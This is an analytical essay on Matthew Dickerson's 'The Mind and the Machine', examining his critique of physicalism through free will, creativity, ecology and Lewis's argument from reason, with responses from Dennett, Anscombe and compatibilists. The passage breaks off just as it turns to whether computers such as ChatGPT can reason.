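# Matthew Dickerson's "The Mind and the Machine" (2011): argument, structure and reception

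## The book, its author, its arrangement and its readers

*The Mind and the Machine* is a 2011 book by Matthew Dickerson, a professor of computer science at Middlebury College in Vermont. Dickerson asks whether human beings are only complex biochemical computers. He thinks they are not, and he gives half the book to a Christian account of the person as the alternative. He writes about philosophy of mind for people who have never studied it.

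Dickerson states his thesis on the last page of the introduction (p. xxvi in the first edition), and Glenn Kreider, who teaches at Dallas Theological Seminary, quotes it in a DTS Voice review of *The Mind and the Machine*. Dickerson argues that a physicalist view of the person, on which people are computing machines, "denies the importance not only of creativity and heroism, but also of healthy ecology". He adds that it also denies the importance of reason and science, which he finds most surprising. In a companion sentence in the 2017 *Introduction* to the Lutterworth Press edition, he claims that someone who takes humans to be both spirit and body, as he does, can affirm all five.

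Dickerson tells his readers that he will look at what naturalism and belief in God each imply for how people live, and that he will not argue from evidence for or against either. But an unwelcome implication does not make a view false. Each chapter therefore needs a second premise, for example that creativity is real and that readers have better grounds for believing in it than for believing physicalism.

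### A computer scientist outside AI

Dickerson earned his first degree at Dartmouth College in 1985 and a doctorate in computer science at Cornell in 1989. Much of his technical work since then has been in computational geometry, the design of algorithms for problems about points and shapes. He also did graduate work in medieval literature, and by 2011 he had written or co-written several books on fantasy, J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis. In *Following Gandalf* (2003) he stressed that moral choice in Tolkien requires free will, and his argument about heroism in *The Mind and the Machine* also depends on free will. The chapters on ecology draw on two studies he co-wrote of Tolkien's and Lewis's environmental thought.

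In a *Featured Interview* with AI and Faith, an organization he advises, Dickerson says that he has never taught an AI class or done AI research, and on the technical side he rates himself "slightly more-knowledgeable than an average bystander". He is interested in whether computers can reason or create, which he regards as philosophical questions that nobody can answer by pointing to ChatGPT or to a brain scan. If he is right, his lack of AI experience matters little, but the book then has to succeed as philosophy, without support from his professional expertise.

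He makes a similar argument about neuroscience in the introduction, where he separates the question of whether the brain is, or can work as, a powerful computer from the question of whether the whole person is one. Neuroscientists may well help answer the first, but Dickerson calls neuroscience irrelevant to the second, because studying a physical brain cannot reveal whether there is anything besides a physical brain. A physicalist can accept that reason and still think neuroscience is relevant. If neuroscientists fully explained memory, mood and moral judgment, they would not have disproved the spirit, but there would be very little left for it to explain.

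### The terms of the argument

Five terms carry most of the book, and Dickerson does not always use them as other philosophers do.

Naturalism is the view that nature is all there is and that nothing supernatural acts on it. If rain ends a drought the day after a village prays for it, a naturalist looks only to the weather for the cause. Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, including the human mind, is physical. To a physicalist, a widow's grief is a physical state. Dickerson treats naturalism, physicalism and materialism as nearly interchangeable, and thinks of physicalism as the materialist view of the mind in particular.

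Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a thirsty man reaches for a glass, his muscles contract because nerves fire, the nerves fire because of something in his brain, and that too has an earlier physical cause. If closure holds, the chain has no gap for a nonphysical wish to fill. In the introduction, Dickerson states a slightly stronger version, that nothing nonphysical ever affects the material world. The weaker version allows, in principle, for an event to have a nonphysical cause as well as a sufficient physical one. He also insists that closure is a philosophical assumption that people mistake for a scientific finding.

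Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, a woman who ordered tea this morning could not have ordered coffee, given the state of the world the night before. Many physicalists reject this claim because they accept that quantum events are random. Dickerson knows this and calls the claim "strict determinism". In his first four chapters, however, he uses "determinism" as a synonym for physicalism, because he argues that a random event in the brain is no more an act of will than a determined one. His point about chance is fair, but the usage is inconvenient because readers have to check whether each conclusion he draws from determinism would also be a problem for a physicalist who believes in chance.

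Dualism is the view that a person is both physical and nonphysical. When someone stubs a toe, the bruise and the nerve signals are bodily, but a dualist holds that the person who feels the pain is more than a body. In the best-known version, from Descartes, mind and body are two separate substances that act on each other. Critics mock this idea as a "ghost in the machine", and Dickerson wants to avoid it. He calls his own position integrative dualism, which holds that body and spirit are distinct but closely joined, and that both are good.

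### Kurzweil and the other opponents

Dickerson's main opponent is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and engineer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil predicted a period of technological change so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This is the Singularity, and by its end nobody could tell biological intelligence from machine intelligence, because the two would have merged. Uploading belongs to the same picture. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to run its pattern on a computer, and the person would carry on there. (Dickerson usually says "downloading".)

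Kurzweil (2022) states the underlying premise about minds in *A conversation on creating a mind*: the brain works by biochemistry instead of electronics but "still processes information", so anyone who understood its algorithms could recreate them in a large enough computer. In the Lutterworth text, Dickerson writes more bluntly that, if humans are complex computers, "maybe we can get rid of" our biological minds and bodies. He is showing where he thinks the view leads, but Kreider attributes the sentence to Kurzweil.

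In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still puts the Singularity at around 2045, and according to his publisher's summary, AI will pass human levels of intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He expects nanotechnology to connect brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. This would extend a biological mind, whereas Dickerson worries most about replacing it. As evidence, Kurzweil offers trends in computing, such as a dollar buying about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out. But Dickerson disputes that a copied pattern would be a person, which trends in computing cannot show, so he could accept all of Kurzweil's dates without changing his argument.

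Dickerson also had a local reason to take such plans seriously. While finishing the first edition, he learned that Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius Satellite Radio, had started a foundation and a related religious organization in Bristol, Vermont, his own town of fewer than 4,000 people. Rothblatt was working toward immortality by transferring consciousness to computers. Kurzweil thanks her in his 2024 acknowledgments for their long collaboration.

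The other four opponents are better known for other things than predicting the future of computers. The publisher's description of Dickerson's *The Mind and the Machine* pairs each with a book:

- Daniel Dennett, a philosopher, argued in *Consciousness Explained* that consciousness is the work of many brain processes running in parallel, with no inner observer watching them.
- Richard Dawkins, a biologist, argued in *The God Delusion* that God almost certainly does not exist and that natural selection accounts for the appearance of design in living things.
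- B. F. Skinner, a psychologist, argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that people's surroundings shape what they do, and that belief in an autonomous inner self stands in the way of improving society.
- Bertrand Russell, a mathematician and philosopher, made his case against religion in the essays that appear in *Why I Am Not a Christian*. Dickerson takes from one of them, written in 1930, the phrase "nobody believes", which he reads as saying that nobody any longer thinks a human is more than matter under material laws. He calls the "nobody" a gross exaggeration.

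Only Dennett and Kurzweil offer anything like a theory of how a brain could amount to a mind. Dawkins and Russell were mainly attacking religion, and Dickerson treats them as spokesmen for naturalism.

### The plan of the book

Dickerson spends most of the introduction trying to persuade readers that the question affects their lives. He lists films in which people enter computers or computers pass for people, from *Tron* to *The Matrix*, and then works through a first example of the question's implications. He matches three good states to three parts of a person: pleasure to the body, happiness to the mind, joy to the spirit. A person can have one without another. Dickerson has been happy standing in an icy river with numb feet because he was holding a fish, and Tolkien's wizard Gandalf has a great joy beneath his sorrow. Dickerson argues that if only the body exists, joy is a reaction in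 the brain, and people who realize this should stop putting up with pain for the sake of joy and pursue pleasure.

That last step does not follow. A physicalist who learns that joy is a brain state has learned what joy is, and can still prefer it to chocolate. The contented angler would still have a reason to stay in the river. Dickerson extends the argument to Western culture, which he describes as pleasure-seeking and quick to treat every mental illness with drugs. He asserts that "the correlation is there" but gives no data linking either habit to physicalism.

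The book has eight chapters in two halves of four, the first titled "Implications of a Human Machine". In chapter 1, "Ghosts, Machines, and the Nature of Light", Dickerson argues that naturalism is widespread and that science cannot decide whether humans are machines. In chapter 2, "Physicalism, Creativity, and Heroism", he turns to the troubling consequences of physicalism, all of which AI and Faith's review of *The Mind and the Machine* traces to the loss of free will. If physical causes settle every act, nobody truly creates anything or freely chooses to suffer for someone else. In chapter 3, "Naturalism and Nature: The Ecology of Physicalism", he applies the same reasoning to the environment and argues that a toxic dump would be just another natural outcome. In chapter 4, "Reason, Science, and the Mind as a Physical Brain", he asks what is left of reasoning, and so of science, if causes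 fix people's beliefs in advance.

In the second half, "The Spiritual Human", Dickerson returns to the same topics in the same order, now assuming that humans are bodily and spiritual beings whom God made in his image. Chapter 5, "Affirming the Creative and the Heroic", replies to chapter 2. Chapter 6, "Body, Spirit, and the Value of Creation", returns to the ecology of chapter 3, and chapter 7, "A Biblical Defense of Reason and Science", addresses the doubts raised in chapter 4. Chapter 8, "The Integrated Person", has no counterpart in the first half. In it, Dickerson brings the human activities covered separately in the previous three chapters together into an account of the whole person.

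The plan is easy to follow, but it makes the debate look two-sided when there are other positions. The philosopher John Searle, for example, accepts a form of naturalism and denies that there is any spirit, yet also denies that the mind reduces to the brain. In a footnote to the introduction, Dickerson praises Searle's work as careful but says he finds the position hard to hold consistently. He leaves out his reasons as beyond the book's scope. A reader convinced by the first half therefore has a reason to give up the machine picture, but not yet a reason to prefer Dickerson's alternative to Searle's.

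Lutterworth's page for Dickerson's *The Mind and the Machine* advertises "a fivefold critique of physicalism" without naming the five parts. These are most likely the five listed in the thesis: creativity, heroism, ecology, reason and science. The page also lists five opponents, and Dickerson's introduction defines five related philosophies, but only the list in the thesis gives five separate criticisms of physicalism.

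### Readers and editions

The introduction to Matthew Dickerson's *The Mind and the Machine* seems written for anyone. Dickerson addresses the reader as "you", writes about basketball and his wife's apple pie, and replaces the technical vocabulary of world views with three plain questions borrowed from the writer Dick Keyes: what exists, what is wrong, and what is the solution? It doesn't require the reader to be a Christian. The book's 2011 blurb is similarly broad, mentioning people interested in science and religion, philosophy or technology, as well as readers of the New Atheists, whose popular attacks on religion included *The God Delusion*. Kurzweil's own website carried this blurb in June 2011, under the heading "good books".

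The rest of the evidence points to a Christian readership. Brazos, the first publisher, is an imprint of Baker, a Christian house in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Publishers Weekly listed its notice of *The Mind and the Machine* (2011) under Religion, and a library in New York State shelves the book at Dewey number 233.5, among works of Christian doctrine about humankind. The academics who endorsed it teach mostly at Christian universities such as Baylor and Biola. Dickerson also presented his case against Kurzweil at Corban, another Christian university, in a lecture titled "Can Computers Reason (and Enjoy Sex)?", which Hilltop reported in *Humans are more than biochemical machines*. In the second half of the book he argues from the Bible, Tolkien and Lewis, which will carry weight mainly with readers who already trust them. The book probably best serves a Christian student who has met physicalism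 in a classroom and wants an answer to it. A secular reader can follow the first four chapters on equal terms, but the rest is addressed to Christians.

Brazos published the first edition of *The Mind and the Machine* in May 2011, with xxvi + 230 pages according to the heading of Nolan's 2013 review. Cascade, an imprint of Wipf and Stock, reissued the book in 2016, and Lutterworth published a British edition in 2017. The later text differs from the first. In the Lutterworth introduction, Dickerson discusses films from as late as 2015, and in the *Foreword* (2017) to that edition, the philosopher Charles Taliaferro recalls first meeting him in 2012. Taliaferro presents the book as a middle way between thinkers who put the mind above the body and thinkers who attend only to the body. The thesis kept its wording but moved from p. xxvi to p. xxx, so page references in reviews of the 2011 edition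 do not fit the later one.

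## Free will, creativity, heroism and care for nature

In chapters 2 and 3 Dickerson argues that anyone who accepts physicalism has to give up free will, and that creativity, heroism and the duty to care for nature go with it. The part about creativity and heroism comes down to these steps:

1. Human beings are wholly physical.
2. Every physical event results from the laws of nature acting on earlier events, or from those laws plus chance.
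3. So everything a person does results from law, or from law plus chance.
4. A free choice needs something more, a will that can itself start a course of action.
5. So nobody makes free choices.
6. Creativity and heroism need free choices.
7. So nobody is creative or heroic.

The argument is valid, so anyone who believes in heroes has to reject a premise. Dickerson rejects the claim that humans are wholly physical. A physicalist who believes in heroes will usually dispute step 4 and argue that a free choice requires less than Dickerson thinks.

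### Chance and choice

A man who sees a stranger fall through the ice on a lake might crawl out, push her to safety and drown. If determinism is true, the state of his brain and the scene in front of him had already settled that he would go. If instead an unpredictable quantum event in one of his neurons tipped him toward going, he might have stayed on the shore with exactly the same past. But he did nothing to make the particle behave as it did, so it gave him only as much control as a coin toss would. This is why Dickerson's thesis, in the Lutterworth Press introduction, covers machines with "random number generators" as well as strictly predictable ones.

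Two of his opponents agree that chance is no help. Russell, in *Has Religion Made Useful Contributions to Civilization*, pointed out that writing a poem or committing a murder moves so much ink or lead that the odd behavior of single electrons makes no difference. In 1978 Dennett sketched a model for people who want chance in free will, in which chance affects which considerations come to mind and the person then weighs them in an orderly way. The Information Philosopher, which is more favorable to such models than Dennett was, quotes his worry that he had put the chance in "an irrelevant place".

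Dickerson seems right about this, but it also raises a problem for his own view. Suppose the man's spirit decided. If his love and courage settled the decision, it was as fixed as before, only by something nonphysical. If nothing settled it, the decision seems as random as a coin toss. Defenders of this sort of free will usually answer that a person can start an action directly, neither by law nor by chance. That may be true, but it is hard to see why only a nonphysical thing could have that power. Believing in a spirit also doesn't commit someone to free will. Dickerson notes in the introduction that some people believe in God and the soul but deny free will, and he sets their view aside.

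### Does the rescuer deserve praise?

Dickerson answers that the man could have stayed on the shore but went, so the rescue started with him and he deserves the credit. If physicalism is true, Dickerson thinks, nobody deserves credit, because the man's death was one more movement of particles. AI and Faith's review of Dickerson says that Mother Teresa would likewise deserve no praise and Hitler no condemnation. Russell came close to the same view. He wrote that if physics alone explains why one man writes a poem and another kills somebody, honoring the first with a statue and hanging the second "would seem absurd".

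A compatibilist, who thinks people can have free will even if determinism is true, would point to the man's reasons for crawling out. He saw the stranger, knew the ice might break, and cared more about her life than about his own safety. He would not have crawled out for a hat. If somebody had shoved another man onto the ice and he had happened to knock the stranger clear, physical causes would have produced that rescue too, but he would not have acted from his own judgment and concern for her. The compatibilist holds that people praise the first man because he did act from them, and that he could do so even if determinism were true.

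The compatibilist cannot say that the man might have stayed put given exactly the same past, or that he was the ultimate author of his own courage. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that this defeats compatibilism. Nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws of nature, and if those together fix what everybody does, nobody has any say over that either. The usual reply is that the man did have a say in the ordinary sense, because his decision was one of the causes of the rescue and the stranger would have drowned without it. This reply does not satisfy people who want more than that, including Dickerson.

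It isn't obvious, though, that the extra freedom would make the rescue more admirable. If the man had survived and said that he couldn't just stand there, nobody would think less of him. The same goes for art. Why Evolution Is True's *Eagleton on Baggini on free will* (2015) quotes the critic Terry Eagleton, who counts "composing a superb sonata" among the things that have "a smack of inner necessity". In his review of a book by the philosopher Julian Baggini, Eagleton agrees that people can be free even when they could not have acted otherwise. The blog describes Eagleton as a theist, so this view is not held only by physicalists defending their own position. A sonata that nobody has written before is new, even if someone with complete knowledge of the composer's brain could have predicted every note.

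### Dennett on free will

AI and Faith's review also says that all five of Dickerson's main opponents "make clear that there is no free will under physicalism". This is wrong about Dennett, who defended free will in two books, *Elbow Room* and *Freedom Evolves*. Logos' *Daniel Dennett’s Choice* gives his position as "we are evolved animals without souls but with free will". *Freedom Evolves* (Dennett, 2004) begins with the tradition that people are responsible agents because they are really souls, "immaterial and immortal clumps of Godstuff" that control their bodies. Dennett wanted to keep the responsibility without the immaterial souls.

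He often uses a toy universe, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by fixed rules. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbors, and an empty cell with exactly three comes alive. Each position has exactly one possible future. The rules cover only individual cells, yet people who watch the grid soon start talking about larger patterns, as Book Excerptise's extracts from *Freedom Evolves* illustrate. A "glider" crawls diagonally across the screen, and an "eater" can consume it in four steps and then repair itself.

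Patterns complex enough to detect an approaching glider and get out of its way would be avoiding harm in a fully deterministic world. Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) identifies the conclusion Dennett wants, that not everything that happens in a deterministic universe need be inevitable. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, and a man who sees a brick coming and ducks has avoided it, even though his ducking had causes. Evolution has produced better and better avoiders. Humans can discuss dangers that are years away and give each other reasons for acting, which makes them the freest so far. On this account regular laws help. Reason's *Freedom Evolves* notes that the complicated processes that produced life could not have arisen if everything were random.

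Dennett treats "could have done otherwise" in a similar way. When a golfer misses a short putt and says she could have made it, on his account she should mean that she sinks most putts like that one, not that she could have sunk it in an exact replay, down to the last atom. We would learn nothing about her ability from such a replay, and he thinks ability is what matters for responsibility.

The obvious objection is that if the past and the laws of nature fixed that the man would duck, the brick was never going to hit him. Dennett can truthfully reply that it would have hit a creature with worse eyesight, but Dickerson wants to know whether this man had more than one possible future, and determinism rules that out. Metapsychology's review of *Freedom Evolves* objects instead that Dennett, who calls the self "the brain's user-illusion of itself", has no agent left to be free. In *Interview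 with Daniel Dennett* (Shevlin, 2019), Dennett compared consciousness to the apps on a phone. He said the screen hides nearly everything that goes on inside, but "you really have those apps" and they really do what they do.

So Dennett gave up the free will that Dickerson wants and defended another kind. Readers of the review would think Dennett had conceded step 4, which he spent two books attacking, but that mistake may be the reviewer's. In his essay about the book, *Biochemical Machines or God’s Image Bearers?* (The High Calling), Dickerson lists Dennett as a physicalist but does not say that he denies free will. Still, neither the introduction nor chapter 3 (*Naturalism and Nature*, Lutterworth Press, 2017) mentions compatibilism. That is a serious omission in a discussion meant for newcomers, because compatibilism is the most popular position among professional philosophers.

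### Can physicalists live by their view?

In a passage that AI and Faith's review quotes, Dickerson argues that even the fiercest deniers of spirit "cannot actually live, speak, and write consistently" as though free will, creativity and heroism were false. This criticism doesn't apply to Dennett, whose theory allows him to praise, blame and argue like anyone else. It applies better to Russell, who thought society should treat a forger like a plague patient, confining him without any idea of guilt. Probably no one could keep up that attitude toward a friend who had robbed them.

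But even if nobody could act on the belief that guilt is unreal, it would not follow that guilt is real. An inability to act on a belief is often evidence only about the believer, not about whether the belief is true. Many people, for example, grip the armrest on a plane even though they know flying is safe.

A better version of the argument is that people who deliberate assume they have more than one option, so a determinist contradicts herself whenever she makes a choice. But she only has to believe that she doesn't yet know what she will choose and that her choosing makes a difference, and both can be true under determinism. Dickerson could also treat the feeling of freedom as evidence, much as people trust their eyes until they have a reason not to. In chapter 3 he asks whether the physicalist picture "feels or rings true", and that should count for something. Physicalists can reply that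 people don't perceive most of the causes of their decisions, so they would feel free whether or not they were.

Russell made the opposite charge. Dickerson takes Russell's phrase "nobody believes" to be about humans being more than matter, but Russell was writing about free will, and his sentence ends "nobody believes it in practice". (AI and Faith's review prints it as "nobody believes in anymore", which omits "in practice".) Russell's evidence was that everyone thinks training can change a person's character and everyone knows that alcohol affects behavior. Dickerson adds some evidence himself in the High Calling essay, where he admits that when he fails morally he would much rather blame his circumstances. If failing to live by a view counted against it, that would count against free will too.

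### Is a polluted river natural?

Dickerson opens chapter 3 with Kurzweil's prediction that people will move into virtual worlds and stop needing bodies. People without bodies have no use for clean air or good soil, so he expects them to care about the earth only as a source of energy for their computers. He is especially frightened by Kurzweil's remark that people entering a new world "had better get rid of traces of the old", though he admits the remark was about making virtual reality more realistic. He also admits that many physicalists reject this future. The argument therefore counts against Kurzweil at most, and even the software people Kurzweil predicts would need a planet that could supply their electricity.

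Dickerson's next argument applies to every physicalist. If humans are wholly part of nature, he argues, so is everything they do, and a river full of sewage is as natural as a clean one. The nature writer Gary Snyder accepts this, and Dickerson quotes him as saying there is "nothing unnatural about New York City, or toxic wastes, or atomic energy". Dickerson then asks whether readers can believe that toxic waste dumps are natural, and says that those who cannot are denying physicalism.

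In his essay "Nature", published posthumously in 1874, John Stuart Mill distinguished two senses of the word. "Nature" can mean everything that happens, or only what happens without human action. Sewage in a river is natural in the first sense but not in the second, because people put it there. A physicalist can accept both descriptions without contradiction. Physicalism implies only that toxic waste dumps are natural in the first sense, which is uncontroversial. Readers who balk at calling them natural have the second sense in mind.

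Mill also thought that neither meaning of "nature" tells anyone how to act. If nature includes everything, everyone follows it whatever they do. If it excludes human action, it still includes storms and diseases, and doctors interfere with it by treating patients. So a physicalist loses little by giving up the complaint that pollution is unnatural, since the better complaint is that it does harm.

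Dickerson allows the physicalist only a narrow case against dumping pollution. The physicalist can argue that it makes life less desirable for most humans and hope that powerful people agree. But animals suffer as well. Dennett told Shevlin that "there's nothing worse than suffering", and explained suffering as interference with what a creature wants to do, attend to or enjoy. He thought some animals can suffer more than others, dogs more than wolves, for example. On that account, an otter choking in a polluted river matters, whatever it is made of. Dickerson would reply that a physicalist's preference for clean water is only programming, and no better than somebody else's preference for luxury. That reply challenges any physicalist morality, and would apply just as much to a physicalist's objection to murder. To defend it, Dickerson would have to show that moral facts need a spiritual basis,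 but in chapter 3 he mostly asserts this.

Dickerson also argues that physicalism leaves no individuals to care for. He compares a human body to a volume of air with about as many particles. Both are clusters of matter obeying the same laws, so he asks why one of them should be called a self. Without selves, he argues, there are no others and no polar bear to protect, only one big system without a purpose. But a bear differs physically from a patch of air. It keeps its temperature steady, heals its wounds and replaces its material while keeping its form, whereas the air drifts apart. Dickerson also asks what "healthy" could mean in a system with no goal of its own, but a bear can thrive or starve whether or not the universe has a purpose.

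Dickerson defines an "other" as a different autonomous self and ties autonomy to free will, yet he counts the polar bear as an other. Either bears have free will, which he does not argue, or a creature can be an other without it. In the second case, the bear can still be an other under physicalism.

Dickerson ends the chapter by conceding that many leading environmental activists are physicalists. He is glad of it, and thinks they behave better than they would if they followed their view consistently.

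### Makers and stewards

Dickerson's alternative account of creativity draws on Tolkien, who called human artists "sub-creators". According to Mind Matters' *The Tolkien Test vs. the Turing Test*, the idea is that people make things because a creative God made them in his own image. God created from nothing, while a novelist or a cathedral builder works with what already exists. Dickerson's 2015 talk on imagination, announced by Chesterton House (2015), had the same theme.

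In the High Calling essay he applies this to Tolkien's story "Leaf by Niggle", about a painter of modest ability. A councillor named Tompkins dismisses Niggle as worthless to society, someone who might at best have made "a serviceable cog of some sort". Dickerson thinks people start treating one another this way once they regard humans as machines, and that doing so insults God's handiwork. He also says there that free will and the responsibility that comes with it make Tolkien's stories heroic literature.

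This gives a reader who already believes in a creator a good reason to value Niggle. But a physicalist can also reject Tompkins's mistake of valuing people only for their usefulness. And the image of God doesn't explain how a free choice works, so the puzzle about the spirit and the coin remains unsolved.

In Chapter 6, Dickerson makes the parallel case for nature. He argues that God made the material world and it is good, so bodies and rivers have worth regardless of their usefulness to anyone. Kreider's review quotes him affirming "the importance and goodness of the body and of physical reality". People are therefore stewards of something that isn't theirs. Dickerson had already discussed this theme in Tolkien with Mars Hill Audio, including the Ents, the giant tree-herders in *The Lord of the Rings*. In October 2011 he discussed Lewis's answer to naturalism in a talk called "Merlin & the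 N.I.C.E.", according to Trinity Western University's *Distinguished Lecture Series presents Matthew Dickerson, Ph.D* (2011). The N.I.C.E. is a scientific institute in Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*. One of its leaders wants to rid the earth of organic life, which is close to what Dickerson fears from Kurzweil.

The historian Lynn White had argued nearly the opposite in "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis" (1967). He blamed Western Christianity for teaching people that God made the world for their benefit. Pagans had believed that trees and springs had guardian spirits, which they had to placate before cutting or damming anything. White argued that by ending this belief, Christianity allowed people to exploit nature without concern for its feelings.

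Dickerson can reply that those Christians misunderstood their own religion. White left room for this reply, since he proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists. But to make it, Dickerson would have to judge Christianity by what it implies and ignore how Christians have behaved, and he does not treat physicalism that way. At the end of chapter 3, he suggests that the world is already suffering the ecological consequences of a view that affirms only the material. White explained the same damage differently, and Dickerson gives no historical evidence there for preferring his own explanation.

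## Reason, computers and the case for an immaterial spirit

In chapter 4 Dickerson argues that physicalists cannot account for reason, which he finds the most surprising part of his thesis. It is also potentially the most damaging part, because physicalists who had to give up reason would lose their grounds for being physicalists, rather than just something they cared about, such as heroism.

Dickerson gave a short version of the argument in his lecture at Corban University. As Hilltop reported it, the steps are these:

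1. Computers cannot reason.
2. If humans are computers, humans cannot reason.
3. Humans do reason.
4. So humans are more than computers.

Hardly anyone denies that humans reason, so the argument depends on the claim that computers cannot. Dickerson supported this claim by arguing that computers cannot tell good commands from bad ones and simply follow their programmed instructions. He seems to have taken this from Dawkins. Reasons for God's *Physicalism and Reason* quotes Dawkins as writing that computers "have no way of telling whether an instruction will have a good effect". Dawkins was comparing them to small children, who believe their parents' warnings about crocodiles in the river and would just as readily believe that they must sacrifice a goat.

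But someone who thinks humans are computers already thinks that some computers reason, and Dickerson can't refute that by describing how ordinary computers behave, since other computers might differ. Even if no computer could reason, a brain might be physical without being a computer, which is roughly what Searle believes, so Dickerson needs an argument that covers every physical system.

He offered one in a lecture at MIT based on chapter 4. According to Reasons for God, he said that reasoning requires a relation between grounds and consequents, which is different in kind from cause and effect. Its account then quotes C. S. Lewis's definition of these terms, but doesn't make clear whether Dickerson also quoted it, and doesn't mention Lewis's best-known critic, Elizabeth Anscombe. Dickerson knew Lewis's work well and put him on the reading list for *Humans, Computers, and Souls*, a seminar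 on the same subject as the book that he taught at Middlebury College in 2012.

### Lewis and Anscombe

Lewis (1947), in *Miracles*, compared two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, a black dog bit him as a child, and this dog is black. The first explanation supports his belief and the second discredits it. Lewis concluded that a thought is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it. Naturalists hold that a mindless universe produces every thought, so by this rule every thought is worthless, including the thought that naturalism is true.

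Anscombe, then a young philosopher, criticized this argument at the Oxford Socratic Club on February 2, 1948. According to Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, she agreed with Lewis that naturalism, as he defined it, was untenable, but thought he had argued against it badly. In her view, he had confused irrational causes with nonrational ones. A childhood terror of black dogs is an irrational cause because it tends to produce unreasonable beliefs, while a firing neuron is nonrational because it is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Knowing that a man has been drinking gives us grounds to doubt his report of snakes, but knowing merely that something in his brain caused his belief does not. She also asked what it could mean to doubt whether valid reasoning is valid.

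Lewis accepted both criticisms in print. But in a short reply, which Victor Reppert quotes in *distinguishing two theses in anscombes* (2021), he said that naturalism still left a difficulty. If naturalism is true, he said, people think a conclusion only because certain earlier events happened, never because it follows from its grounds.

Lewis built the revised chapter of 1960, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, around this point, replacing ten of the original sixteen paragraphs with twenty-five new ones. If Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday, the lobster caused his illness. When we say he must be ill because he hasn't got up, we are giving a ground for believing that he is ill, since staying in bed didn't make him ill. Lewis argued that a reasoned belief needs both a cause, since it is an event, and a ground, since otherwise it could be true only by luck. To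 explain how the ground could influence the event, he proposed that one thought can cause another by "being seen to be, a ground for it". Someone can know that Grandfather is still in bed, and that he always rises early when well, without putting the two together.

Lewis thought that a complete account in terms of natural causes leaves no room for this seeing. Van Inwagen (2011), in *C. S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism*, says Lewis was trying to prove that if naturalism is true, none of our beliefs is based on reasoning.

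The revision is better because Lewis no longer warns readers that reason may not work. He and the naturalist agree that it does but disagree about what could explain it. Smilde reports that Anscombe also thought it was an improvement, but in 1981 she wrote that there was still no answer to Lewis's own question about how grounds are connected with the actual occurrence of a belief.

### Adding 7 and 5

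Leadership University's *Lecture #3* sets out Lewis's revised argument in steps. One step is that if grounds do not causally influence what people infer, people's inferences are not in general reasonable. A physicalist can accept this step but deny that physicalism rules out such influence. A pocket calculator shows how a physical system might allow it.

Someone presses 7, plus, 5 and equals, and the calculator shows 12. Suppose its adding circuit works in binary, where 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. It starts with the right-hand column, where 1 and 1 make 0 with 1 to carry. The next column has 1, 0 and the carried 1, which again make 0 with 1 to carry. The third has 1, 1 and the carried 1, which make 1 with 1 to carry into the fourth column. The result is 1100, or 12. Transistors do all of this, and every change of voltage has a sufficient physical cause.

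The calculator's answer also depends on arithmetic. Engineers arranged the circuit so that its states are related to one another as the numbers are, and if the user had pressed 8 instead of 7, the display would have shown 13. Lewis asked how a mere lack of logical grounds could prevent a belief from occurring. In the calculator, the wiring prevents the wrong answer. According to Reasons for God, cause and effect cannot govern everything if brains can respond to logical relations, but the calculator is governed by cause and effect and also responds to logical relations, at least in this limited sense.

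The obvious reply is that the calculator gets its sums right only because people who could already add designed it. An essay in Church Life Journal makes this argument about computers in general, attributing their computing to a creative intellect that acts on the materials from outside. Physicalists answer that natural selection designed brains. For example, an animal that sees three wolves go into a thicket and two come out is more likely to survive if it can work out that one is still there.

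Lewis had two objections to this. He argued that natural selection can only improve an animal's responses, which might serve it well without ever becoming insight. He also thought it circular to defend reasoning by appeal to evolution, because people know about evolution only through reasoning. The charge of circularity works against somebody trying to prove to a skeptic that reason is reliable, but not against somebody who takes that for granted, as Lewis did, and wants to know how reason arose. The first objection has some force. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow survives with many false beliefs, if it has beliefs at all, and natural selection gives people less reason to trust their metaphysics than their counting.

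The calculator example also leaves out what Lewis cared about most, the insight that one thing follows from another. One child may have memorized that 7 and 5 make 12, while another sees that moving 3 from the 5 to the 7 makes 10 and leaves 2. Unlike the calculator, which understands nothing, the second child understands why the answer has to be 12. A physicalist will probably say that her understanding consists of further abilities, such as explaining the answer, correcting a friend who says 13 and using the same trick on 8 and 6, and that a more complicated physical system could have them all. Lewis would say that she could have all those abilities without the insight. It's hard to know how to settle this, but bringing in a spirit doesn't obviously help, since nobody has explained how a spirit would have that insight either.

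At the end of the book's first half, in a passage quoted in Kreider's review, Dickerson argues that people normally act as though their beliefs "could also be causes of effects in the physical realm" (p. 117), and that if they are right, something exists beyond physical nature. But a physicalist can agree that beliefs have physical effects. If a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining, the physicalist says that her belief is a state of her brain and that this state moved her arm. Dickerson's conclusion follows only if beliefs are not physical, which is what he is trying to prove.

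His worry is stronger when it concerns what the belief means. If the electrical and chemical properties of her brain were enough to move her arm, it seems to make no difference that the belief was about rain. The physicalist can reply that the brain state moves her arm toward the umbrella because of how her brain is organized, and that her brain came to be organized that way because such states usually occur when there is rain. Many philosophers find this reply incomplete, and the problem of meaning is the part of the argument from reason that is hardest for physicalists to answer.

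### Can computers reason?

Dickerson told AI and Faith that pointing to a system such as ChatGPT cannot settle this question, and a recent result in mathematics is a good test of that claim.

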